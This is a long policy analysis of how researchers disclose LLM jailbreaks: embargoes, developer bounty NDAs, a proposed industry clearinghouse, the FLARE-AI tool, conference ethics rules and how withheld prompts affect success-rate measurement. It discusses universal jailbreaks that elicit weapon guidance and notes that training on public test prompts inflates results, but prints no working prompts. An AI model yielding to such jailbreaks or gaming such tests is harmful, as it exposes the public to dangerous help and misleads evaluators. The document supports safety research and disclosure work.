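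Project Zero's reason for publishing unrepaired flaws applies less well to jailbreaks. Project Zero argues that attackers gain little because a report typically covers one part of an attack, and making that part usable takes a lot more work. A tested jailbreak prompt can be used with almost no further work. CERT/CC set a more useful precedent when it introduced its 45-day rule. According to Government Technology, it planned to publish flaws on that schedule but withhold exploits.

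A jailbreak researcher can publish the attack pattern at the deadline, along with the models affected and what each developer did about it, but withhold the prompts. This puts less pressure on the developer than a threat to release everything. But a company's customers and regulators would still care that it left a serious jailbreak unrepaired for two months.

Splitting the publication in this way also helps with very dangerous jailbreaks. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic gives vendors less time when a flaw is severe, since users have more to lose from a slow repair. Neither argument supports releasing a working prompt for weapon instructions on day 31. Researchers can tell the developer and warn customers quickly, but be more cautious with the prompt and release it later.

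#### Models that nobody can recall

Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded stay vulnerable after researchers report a jailbreak to the developer, however long the embargo lasts.

The closest precedent in software security for a flaw in a downloadable model may be Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor chips that were already inside people's computers. Project Zero gave the chipmakers 216 days to deal with them, one of only ten extensions in 2,103 cases. Vendors could still reduce the danger with software updates, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it will never install an update that makes it refuse.

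A short embargo can still protect honest users by giving the developer time to strengthen the next version, and companies that offer the model to the public time to add their own filters or replace it. These companies need to know that something is wrong, but they may not need the details. Willis (2025) announced a trial of such a warning at Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline, but reveal nothing about how the flaw worked. The notice was meant for companies that build on other companies' products and might otherwise not know a fix was coming.

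Willis argued that the notices wouldn't help attackers, because everyone knows that complex software has flaws. This applies to jailbreaks too, because AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the argument fails if the notice also reveals that the jailbreak took ten minutes to find. Once the companies that want to protect their users have done so, waiting longer won't get the downloaded copies fixed. The researcher can then describe the weakness in general terms, but has no repair to wait for before releasing the prompts.

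### Which developers accept reports

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described how a researcher could report a jailbreak to each of the large developers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to do so. Both ran bug bounty programmes that paid outsiders for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researcher had to apply, be accepted, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then graded the submission by rules the researcher couldn't see.

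OpenAI's NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's programme needed the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak to outsiders, "even resolved ones". Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that neither company's terms clearly permitted participants to warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks was much more open. Anthropic set it up on HackerOne, a platform for receiving flaw reports, when it published its draft severity scale after the Fable 5 suspension. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone could submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers could publish once they had agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they could report the same jailbreak to other vendors. But the programme paid nothing and covered only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and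 Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure from the suspension. That is plausible, but cyber flaws, unlike weapon instructions, also have established disclosure practices.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. xAI did give an email address for problems with its models, and Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence that it would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether to wait, try someone else or warn the public.

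Testers with contacts at developers do only slightly better. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which has contacts at several of them. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have interests of their own. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and had his own report ignored. FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for public bodies, and it could benefit if companies had to take outside testing more seriously. But it also needs good relations with the companies that Gleave criticises. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily correct any error in the two men's most important evidence, the wording of the secrecy terms. The claims about silence and disputed severity depend more on the men's own experience.

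### Why developers resist

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and a form for reporting illegal material. The button produced no acknowledgement, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked.

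Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides could be right, since a company may be able to block one class within days and still need years to build a model that resists new ones. But a long repair is a poor reason for having nowhere to send a report, because a developer facing years of work needs to start early.

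A stronger reason for excluding jailbreaks, though not one that Google gives, is the work of reading submissions. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, which announces changes to the company's ordinary bug bounty, reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023. The average report is also three times as long, partly because AI agents now write many of them. A jailbreak programme could create even more work, because someone can change a few words of a prompt and submit it as a new discovery. Google could reduce the number of submissions by paying only for new techniques or for the most dangerous kinds of harm, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

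The same announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it shows that Google is willing to be open about software flaws. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is also part of the reason developers ignore reports. If a developer records a warning and someone later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the record to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, and OpenAI's initial support for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it cares about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, since the researcher keeps a copy and can testify that the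 company knew.

### When an embargo never ends

A temporary embargo is easy to defend. The researcher stays quiet for a few months while the developer fixes the jailbreak, and then the public learns what happened. Under an NDA with no end date, the developer gets the researcher's silence without having to do anything in return. It can leave the jailbreak unfixed or fix it badly, and the only outsider who knows has promised not to tell anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

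Anthropic's position looks awkward when compared with how it handles software flaws. From January 2027, it will give other companies 30 days to repair a serious flaw before it publishes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, that policy doesn't generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. If the company keeps the weapons programme's terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted them, a participant could still be waiting for permission to publish years after Anthropic had repaired the jailbreak.

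Anthropic could reply that a working jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons is far more dangerous than most software flaws, and that releasing it too soon could get people killed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has fixed it, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks to design explosives and plan attacks. The company could add that a "resolved" jailbreak can remain dangerous, because the fix may not cover related prompts and the jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model.

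This is a good argument for keeping some prompts secret for a long time. It is a much weaker argument for hiding that somebody found a universal jailbreak, how severe it was and how long the repair took, because none of that would help a terrorist build anything. It does not support stopping a researcher from warning a competing developer whose model is still vulnerable. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements covered all three kinds of disclosure.

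How much the agreements suppress depends on how often the companies consent to publication, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures on this. If companies agreed to nine requests out of ten, the terms would be less restrictive in practice than they look on paper, but the companies would still be deciding which of their own failures the public hears about.

Strict terms can also lead to the early releases they are meant to prevent. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effect of an NDA before reporting a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some who won't sign keep quiet, and others publish their jailbreaks on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found users of the forum Hacker News objecting to the terms of an OpenAI bounty for biological jailbreaks. One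 complaint was that people who signed had no recourse if the company rejected their submission. A few comments aren't enough to tell how many capable testers stay away, but they match CERT/CC's long experience with software.

### Limited secrecy and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. The first is to limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This is close to the rule of publishing patterns and withholding exploits, but with a delay before the patterns can be published. It would address the main complaint about suppression without making any prompts public.

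They also want each developer to publish its rules for grading jailbreaks. Each company now decides how serious its own failures are, and a finding that one developer rates as critical may hardly interest another. The rules should be detailed enough for an expert in the subject to apply. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers could overrule the expert, but the company would have to include those decisions in its public statistics. Rules for biological weapons would have to be written carefully, since a precise list of what makes an answer dangerous could itself help someone.

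The third change is for developers to accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm, because some bounties last only a month or two and cover a single product. The fourth is for them to share jailbreaks and fixes with each other regularly. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged such an agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it fully and to report publicly how much they use it.

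In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would handle reports for the whole industry. If a researcher found a jailbreak that worked on three companies' models, it would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher submits the jailbreak once, after the clearinghouse has checked who she is and she has signed a limited NDA.
2. The clearinghouse grades it by a common standard and asks outside specialists whether the model's dangerous-looking answers are correct.
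3. It tells all three developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and starts an embargo with a limit.
4. The developers repair their models and share examples for training their filters.
5. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes an account under her own name and receives a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse publishes statistics on how many jailbreaks it has received, how severe they were, and how long each model took to repair.

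Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed extending the disclosure system used for software to AI flaws unrelated to security. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, called for a central body to receive red-teaming results, and Longpre and Appel proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" in 2025. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, shows that such a body can last for decades.

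A jailbreak clearinghouse would have less power than CERT/CC, though. A software vendor that ignores CERT/CC knows that the flaw will become public after 45 days. A clearinghouse couldn't responsibly threaten to release a prompt for making nerve agents, so it would rely mainly on naming the developers that hadn't fixed their models. Companies that worry about their reputations would respond to that, but the makers of some open-weight models might not.

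The clearinghouse would also hold the world's best collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. It could reduce the danger by deleting prompts once developers had confirmed their repairs, but developers then couldn't test new models against old jailbreaks unless they had kept copies. If the developers pay the bounties and help write the grading standard, the clearinghouse will also need protection against companies that threaten to leave when they dislike a grade.

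### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a first attempt at part of this. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released the free, open-source tool on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Anyone can use it to report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. It covers far more than jailbreaks, including leaks of private data.

The tool begins with simple questions, such as whether the flaw has caused real harm and whether someone acted maliciously, then shows only the parts of the form that apply. DCOD's *Signalement des failles d'IA* (2026) counts up to thirty items, six of them compulsory. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper that introduces the tool, the compulsory items identify the reporter and the system, classify and describe the flaw, list the kinds of harm, and record the time. The tool produces a machine-readable report in a standard format,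 and the reporter downloads it and chooses who should get it.

This saves a researcher from writing the same report many times. *FLARE-AI* examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that each company and watchdog has its own form, asks for different information, and rarely passes reports on.

FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports on a central server, as DCOD explains. Thieves therefore can't steal a collection of jailbreaks from it, but it also can't do much of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse, such as checking whether a developer has made a repair, enforcing an embargo or publishing statistics on delays. It deals with the problem of having several developers to tell, but not with partial repairs or open-weight models.

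At first, it also delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take part, and Zhu and colleagues called the July release a demo. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave credited it with sending reports into CERT/CC's coordination process, but still described it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage. Developers that don't answer email may ignore these reports too, even if they are well formatted.

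A law could make reports harder to ignore. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* mentions a US bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, set standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database. The database could provide the record of reports that FLARE-AI lacks. If it also held working prompts, the government would have to guard them.

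## What published studies and conferences do

Jailbreak researchers have no clearinghouse, so they make their own disclosure decisions, and some explain them in a short ethics statement in the paper. The table compares the statements in *ADVERSA* (2026), *OTTER* (2026) and *Blind Compliance* (2026) with the release rules that Maple and colleagues wrote for the MLCommons benchmark.

| Source | Were developers told? | What was withheld | What was released | Reason given |
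|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | No | The prompts that worked, and descriptions of two test goals | The general kinds of jailbreak that worked; full materials for researchers on request | These kinds were already public, but the exact wording could help attackers |
| *OTTER* | OpenAI, before submission | The ethics statement names nothing | An account of why the weakness exists, with recommended defences | The weakness comes from how safeguards are built, so others need to know about it |
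| *Blind Compliance* | The ethics statement doesn't mention it | The ethics statement names nothing | The text of a jailbreak already in circulation | The analysis needed the text, and people who share jailbreaks already had it |
| Maple and colleagues | Developers should learn the general cause of a failure | Prompts, templates, code and detailed settings | Pooled results and scoring rules | Details would help attackers, and would let developers tune models to the test |

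Telling developers and withholding material are separate decisions, and researchers have combined them in all four possible ways. *ADVERSA* told no developers and withheld its prompts. *REPRO* (October 2026) also told no developers but released its code and seed prompts. *UNIATTACK* (June 2026) told four developers and shared its templates. FAR.AI's team gave developers its full transcripts and published only two shortened ones. These examples don't show what most researchers do.

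### What "already known" can justify

Both *ADVERSA* and *Blind Compliance* argue that attackers already have the relevant knowledge, but *ADVERSA* withholds its prompts while *Blind Compliance* reprints a jailbreak. These decisions are compatible because different things were public. The jailbreak in *Blind Compliance* was already circulating, so reprinting it helped attackers little. For *ADVERSA*, only the general kinds of jailbreak were public. Naming them told attackers nothing new, but the exact prompts could have saved attackers work, which was a good reason to withhold them.

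That is a poor reason for not telling any developers. A company can know about a kind of jailbreak without knowing that its current model is still vulnerable to it, and the exact prompts would let the company check. If a prompt is too useful to attackers to publish, it is probably also useful enough to the developer to send privately. *ADVERSA* tested models from only three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), so contacting them would have taken little effort.

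OpenAI had a channel for security reports, which *OTTER* used in the same year. Google excluded jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, and a defender of the decision could argue from this that developers don't want another report about an old trick. But that is a reason to keep the report short and say plainly that the technique is old.

*ADVERSA* also argues that publishing exact prompts would help attackers "without commensurate research benefit", but it offers the full materials to researchers who want to repeat the study. The prompts evidently have some research value, so a better argument would be that few people need them and those people can ask. Access then depends on one author, who has to answer the request and decide who counts as a researcher. The controlled access that Maple and colleagues allow auditors is more reliable, because they also want the evidence stored securely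 with timestamps. They don't think a developer's word about its own results is enough.

*Blind Compliance* argues plausibly that its analysis required the jailbreak's text. This justifies quoting the parts it discusses, and quoting the rest probably did little harm because the jailbreak was already public. But the paper also adds an interpretation that wasn't public. It acknowledges in its ethics statement that this could make similar jailbreaks more common or more effective, but judges that security researchers are more likely to benefit. That may well be right, but the fact that the jailbreak was already public doesn't justify publishing the new interpretation.

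The reason stated in *OTTER* supports publishing more than it supports the choice of whom to notify. If a weakness comes from a common way of building safeguards, a private message to one company won't reach every affected developer, but a public account of the pattern might. By the same reasoning, other developers with similar safeguards should also have received advance notice, but the statement mentions only OpenAI. It also restricts the tool to controlled security audits, but only honest users will respect that restriction.

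### What larger surveys have found

Larger surveys of disclosure and research ethics cover neighbouring fields, not jailbreak papers alone. The closest to jailbreak research is *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language technology. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language.) It found that 41 of the papers did not discuss ethics and that none declared coordinated disclosure with a developer.

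For some of these papers, the researchers had no outside developer to notify, because they attacked simple models they had trained themselves. But papers on attacks against newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either. Some researchers may have contacted a developer without saying so in the paper, so disclosure may be more common than the count suggests.

Computer security researchers report disclosure much more often. In *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026) found it in 16 of 23 security papers but only 4 of 19 papers on privacy violations, though these samples are small. They also read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences, going back to 2018, and found that most didn't specifically require disclosure. The habit seems to come more from what reviewers and colleagues expect than from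 written rules, which would explain why it hasn't automatically spread to AI researchers who publish elsewhere.

Even in computer security, readers can rarely tell from a published paper how its authors reasoned about ethics. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports this finding from a survey of 1,154 papers, of which 257 (22%) mention disclosing vulnerabilities. Many papers have no vulnerability to disclose, so the 22% isn't a compliance rate. Studies with human subjects do better, with 102 of 116 including ethical considerations. These studies often need approval from an ethics board, so their authors have to think through the ethics before they start.

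Researchers who withhold prompts have not necessarily thought about misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyber attacks, and finds that half released their code or prompts. Of the 27 papers that did, 19 acknowledged that the work was dual-use, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. If fear of misuse were the main reason for withholding, one would expect the opposite. Some researchers may simply not have got round to publishing their code.

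Withholding was also often the only concrete precaution. Counting even general advice to defenders, the survey found countermeasures in 11 of the papers that released material and 7 of those that withheld it. The difference could easily be chance, but it does not support the idea that teams that withheld material were more careful.

Lent and colleagues think withholding code can be a failing. They found that 36% of the papers they reviewed had no usable public code, counting broken links and empty repositories. They argue that this helps attackers, because a criminal will make time to rebuild an attack from the paper, while a busy defender may not. They recommend releasing code where appropriate, and asking whether to publish a paper at all if its code is too dangerous to release.

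Releasing code publicly is close to the opposite of "patterns, not exploits", and it suits ordinary software better than jailbreaks. Thousands of companies may need to test their own systems for a software flaw, and public code helps them do that. When a jailbreak affects a hosted model, researchers can send the prompts privately to the developer, so a paper can be worth publishing even if its code should stay private.

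### The rules of four conferences

Conferences decide what gets published, so they can push researchers to explain themselves. USENIX Security is a major computer security conference, NeurIPS and ICML are major machine-learning conferences, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs conferences on language technology. The sources for their current rules are USENIX, NeurIPS (2026), ICML's *Research Ethics* and *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024).

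| Conference | Discussing harm | Telling developers | Sharing materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encourages an ethics appendix; reviewers assess ethics in any case | Sets no explicit requirement in its call | Requires authors to share materials or explain why they can't |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Asks for the known or expected consequences | Tells authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure | Asks for enough information to reproduce the results |
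| ICML 2026 | Expects discussion of risks tied directly to the work; speculative ones may be left out | Has no rule of its own, but refers to the NeurIPS code | Encourages authors to submit code, and considers its availability when choosing papers |
| ACL | Asks about risks in a checklist | Requires at least 30 days' notice of a new technique | Requires any promised code or data by publication |

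#### ACL's 30-day rule

ACL has the most definite rule on notifying developers. Since 25 April 2025, authors who describe a new way of making a model behave harmfully have had to try to contact its developer at least 30 days before the work appears anywhere, including as a preprint. They must document whom they contacted, how and when, and any reply. The 30 days can overlap with peer review, so a team that writes to the developer on the day it submits may not have to delay publication.

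Early notice also avoids a problem for reviewers. Lent and colleagues cite a case from Kohno and colleagues in which a company employee, reviewing an anonymous paper, learns of a severe flaw in the company's software. Reporting the flaw would protect users but break the confidentiality owed to the authors. If the authors have already told the company, the reviewer doesn't face this choice.

Leon Derczynski co-wrote both the ACL policy and the survey that found no declared disclosures. The survey recommends giving developers 60 to 90 days' notice, while ACL requires at least 30. Thirty days will be too short for some repairs, and the rule doesn't limit what researchers can publish afterwards. A team could email a developer, get no answer, and publish every prompt a month later without breaking this rule.

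The rule covers only "a specific and previously unpublished adversarial technique". *ADVERSA* and *Blind Compliance* would probably be exempt, since one used kinds of jailbreak that were already public and the other reprinted a public text. The exemption spares developers many repetitive messages, but it also means nobody has to tell a company when an old technique starts working on its new model.

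Notifying developers can take a lot of work. Lent and colleagues point out that AI researchers are expected to test more and more models, while disclosure depends on personal correspondence. A team that tests 30 models from 12 developers might have to send and document 12 sets of emails. Standard reports like those FLARE-AI produces could save some of the writing, but someone would still have to answer the replies.

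ACL Rolling Review, which handles many ACL papers, has a less strict checklist for authors. It suggests precautions such as controlled access and publishing defences alongside attacks, and authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. Editors can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to give either the requested information or a justification.

#### NeurIPS and ICML

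NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works only if the owner has a sensible procedure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that some developers had none for jailbreaks, which leaves authors with nothing to follow, and that others required secrecy.

Under the same code of ethics, papers should include enough information to reproduce their results. For a paper that introduces a jailbreak, this may also be enough to reproduce the jailbreak. Authors can meet the requirement with a description instead of software code, but a full description gives limited protection, since Fang and colleagues' program rebuilt jailbreaks from papers that came without code. The code of ethics doesn't specify which duty should take priority. In practice the conference is flexible. It tells reviewers that a "no" on its checklist is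 typically not a reason to reject a paper. Its ethics reviewers can only advise, though the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call for firmer reproducibility requirements in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*.

ICML doesn't require code, but it tells authors that reproducibility and easy access to code will count in its decisions. A team that withholds its attack code for good reasons could be at a disadvantage against one that releases everything. When ICML accepts a paper, it also publishes the supplementary material that the authors originally submitted, so any working prompts attached for reviewers to check will become public.

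### Limiting harm and sharing materials at USENIX Security

USENIX Security addresses the conflict between the two duties in more detail. Its reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but it also wants authors to release the artifacts (code, datasets and other materials) that others need to evaluate the main findings. Every paper must have an "Open Science" appendix that describes the artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors can't provide them.

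USENIX accepts that some artifacts can't be public, and its call for papers lists licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects as possible reasons. A jailbreak team could cite adversarial risk as a reason to withhold its prompts. It should still submit them for review if at all possible, marked as material that will stay private, and only the committee members assigned to the paper may see them. Anything the team can safely release must be public before USENIX gives the paper final acceptance.

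Showing the prompts and answers to reviewers but not the public is a sensible compromise, because a reviewer who doubts a reported success rate can look at them without giving them to attackers. But access doesn't guarantee a thorough check. USENIX has a committee that tests whether artifacts work and reproduce the results, but this evaluation is optional for accepted papers. Readers who have doubts after publication also can't see the prompts and answers.

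USENIX doesn't define adversarial risk, so a team could claim it for prompts that produce rude jokes as well as for prompts that produce weapon instructions. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions* for the 2026 conference, authors whose justification for withholding an artifact didn't convince the reviewers had to submit it or have their paper rejected. The 2027 call doesn't repeat this rule.

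USENIX has also relaxed its rule on ethics appendices. Under its 2026 call, every paper needed one, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics statements were missing or inadequate. For 2027 the appendix is optional. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and wants to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks.

That is reasonable for most security research, but it means that a team withholding its jailbreak prompts must explain why in the Open Science appendix, while a team publishing them doesn't have to discuss who might use them. Reviewers can still ask about this or reject the paper, but the publishing team has to explain itself only if a reviewer notices the problem. Requiring a few sentences on this from anyone who releases working attacks would correct the imbalance without bringing back the appendix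 for everyone.

Authors who want to give a developer more time can ask USENIX for an embargo. A paper accepted in the first round would normally appear after 14 January 2027, but the conference will hold it until 11 August on request. The delay helps only if the authors don't disclose their findings in the meantime. USENIX lets them post a preprint or announce a vulnerability during the review, and it doesn't require them to warn the developer first.

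Some authors can't show their evidence even to reviewers, because they have signed a bounty programme's secrecy agreement. USENIX accepts such agreements as a reason for not submitting artifacts, as long as the authors explain the omission. The company whose model was jailbroken writes the agreement, and if it allows the paper to be published, reviewers have to judge the main result without seeing the evidence.

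## What open evaluation loses when attacks are withheld

When researchers withhold their prompts and the model's answers, readers have to take the success rate on trust. Outsiders use open evaluation to repeat results, compare defences and hold developers to their safety claims. It also lets people test a model without being hired by its developer. The case for withholding assumes that defenders gain mainly from knowing an attack's general pattern, and that anyone who needs the details can get them privately. These assumptions hold much better for some uses of open evaluation than for others, so how much is lost depends on what readers want to do.

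### Repeating a result

Suppose a paper reports that a jailbreak succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, counting any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Under a stricter standard that counts only answers that would help someone do harm, just 30 of those answers qualify. The other 60 repeat the question, go off topic or give advice too vague to follow. Readers who have only the attack's general pattern and the 90% figure can't tell whether the jailbreak produces dangerous help or mostly useless answers.

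If these readers had the prompts, ran them again and got 25 useful answers, they wouldn't know whether the reported rate was inflated or the developer had since strengthened the model. An outsider could settle the question by grading the saved answers again, and a random sample of 20 of the 100 would be enough. A true rate of 90% would give about 18 useful answers in the sample and a true rate of 30% about 6, a gap too large to blame on luck. But the useful answers are also what a criminal would want, so a team that asked about weapons can't simply post them.

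Readers need the prompts to test whether the weakness still exists. They need the code, or an exact account of the procedure, to learn which answers the researchers chose to grade. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who criticize other people's grading, admit that the thesis behind their own paper doesn't fully specify which answers each grader received.

### Exaggerated success rates

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against OpenAI's GPT-4. The original paper had printed part of an answer that looked like the start of bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues read full answers, they found nothing that anyone could act on. They found the same problem with several other jailbreaks and concluded that substantial exaggeration was "perhaps more common than not". They could discover this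 because the method was public. If the original paper had included only a pattern and a shortened answer, its claim would have been much harder to challenge.

Their remedy, StrongREJECT, combines 313 harmful requests with a grader that scores each answer as follows:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The "refused" rating is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense scores 0, the same as one that refuses. To test the StrongREJECT grader, the team had five people rate each of 1,361 answers. Counting every non-refusal as a success gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT's scores averaged about 0.01 higher.

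Better graders haven't ended the disagreement. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight graders from such papers on the same 1,040 answers from two small models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. All eight graders agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of them failures, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 answers that a human reader judged successful.

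The human reader was one of the researchers, and Wan and colleagues don't treat her labels as the truth. They are releasing the answers, the graders' verdicts and the human labels, with a content warning, so anyone who disagrees can regrade the answers. The release probably adds little harm, because the requests were already public and the models are old and available for anyone to download.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) similarly concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the grader than on the jailbreak. The grader it proposes errs toward missing real successes rather than reporting false ones. That suits a researcher who wants to avoid exaggeration, but a developer checking for dangerous failures might prefer false positives.

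### Whether a jailbroken model can still help

Souly and colleagues also suggested why so many answers were empty. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the model less capable. A criminal who got past the safeguards might therefore get worse help than the model could normally give.

This loss is hard to measure when the questions are about weapons, because few people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, then jailbreaking the models and marking their responses. They define the jailbreak tax as (B − J) / B, where B is the share of correct answers from the original model and J is the share among the answers that the jailbroken model gives. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken,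 the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92%.

These results could make jailbreaks look less dangerous than they are today. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on biology and other science questions, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The team, which works for Anthropic, advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a strong model much less capable. The main test used multiple-choice questions, and the loss may be larger when a model has to carry out a long task. In a preliminary experiment with long tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% under a selection of the jailbreaks.

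Anthropic was well placed to run this study because outsiders had already sent it jailbreaks through its bounty programme, and government testers had developed others. Earlier studies had relied mainly on published jailbreaks. Private sharing worked for the developer here, but people who want to check the developer's work must also be able to get the jailbreaks privately.

### Comparing defences

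A hospital choosing between two chatbots wants to know which is harder to jailbreak, and a developer wants to know whether a new filter works better than the old one. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can settle such questions only if they measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. They compare this to a medical trial, where a new drug isn't shown to be better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

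A pattern doesn't show whether a comparison meets either condition. Wan and colleagues give an example in which two graders ranked the same two models in opposite orders on identical answers. One grader gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, a difference that could be due to chance. The other gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human reader found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The second grader had flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human reader considered harmless, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It had apparently penalised the model for mentioning bombs in its refusals, a mistake nobody could have found from the two percentages.

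The procedure matters as much as the grader. Nguyen and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on one model, and the first led the second by 32 percentage points. After they changed how many answers each jailbreak could produce and how one jailbreak searched, the first trailed the second by 50 points.

A fair comparison therefore requires the same requests, jailbreaks, number of attempts and grader for every model. The hospital doesn't need access to the prompts, because it can rely on a tester such as MLCommons or FAR.AI, which puts every model through the same test and keeps the prompts private. The developer of a new filter has a harder task, because showing that it beats existing filters requires either the prompts or a tester willing to run them, and a small company may get neither.

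### When developers train on the test

Publishing the prompts also makes comparisons less reliable, because developers can train their models on them. Suppose a benchmark has 200 public prompts that succeed 40% of the time against a model. The developer trains the model to refuse them, and the rate falls to 2%. A researcher then writes 200 new prompts that exploit the same weaknesses, and these succeed 35% of the time. The 38-point improvement on the public prompts therefore overstates the improvement against new ones, which is only about 5 points. This can happen unintentionally, since a developer that collects training text from the web may collect the prompts too.

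There is little evidence that models have been trained against published jailbreak tests. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of a well-known jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1. They suggested that newer models may have been trained against the jailbreak, but those models could also have been more robust in general. Still, Maple and colleagues gave this risk as one reason for keeping the MLCommons prompts private.

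Keeping prompts secret so that models aren't trained on the test has nothing to do with preventing misuse, and would make sense even for a test of whether a chatbot tells rude jokes. It is also a reason to withhold prompts from the developer, whereas preventing misuse is a reason to share them. *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, an essay on a mirror site of the forum LessWrong, takes the idea of withholding furthest. It argues that testers should be free to keep their jailbreaks from the company altogether, because otherwise the company can use its far greater resources to patch each example in turn without ever showing that it could have prevented the next one.

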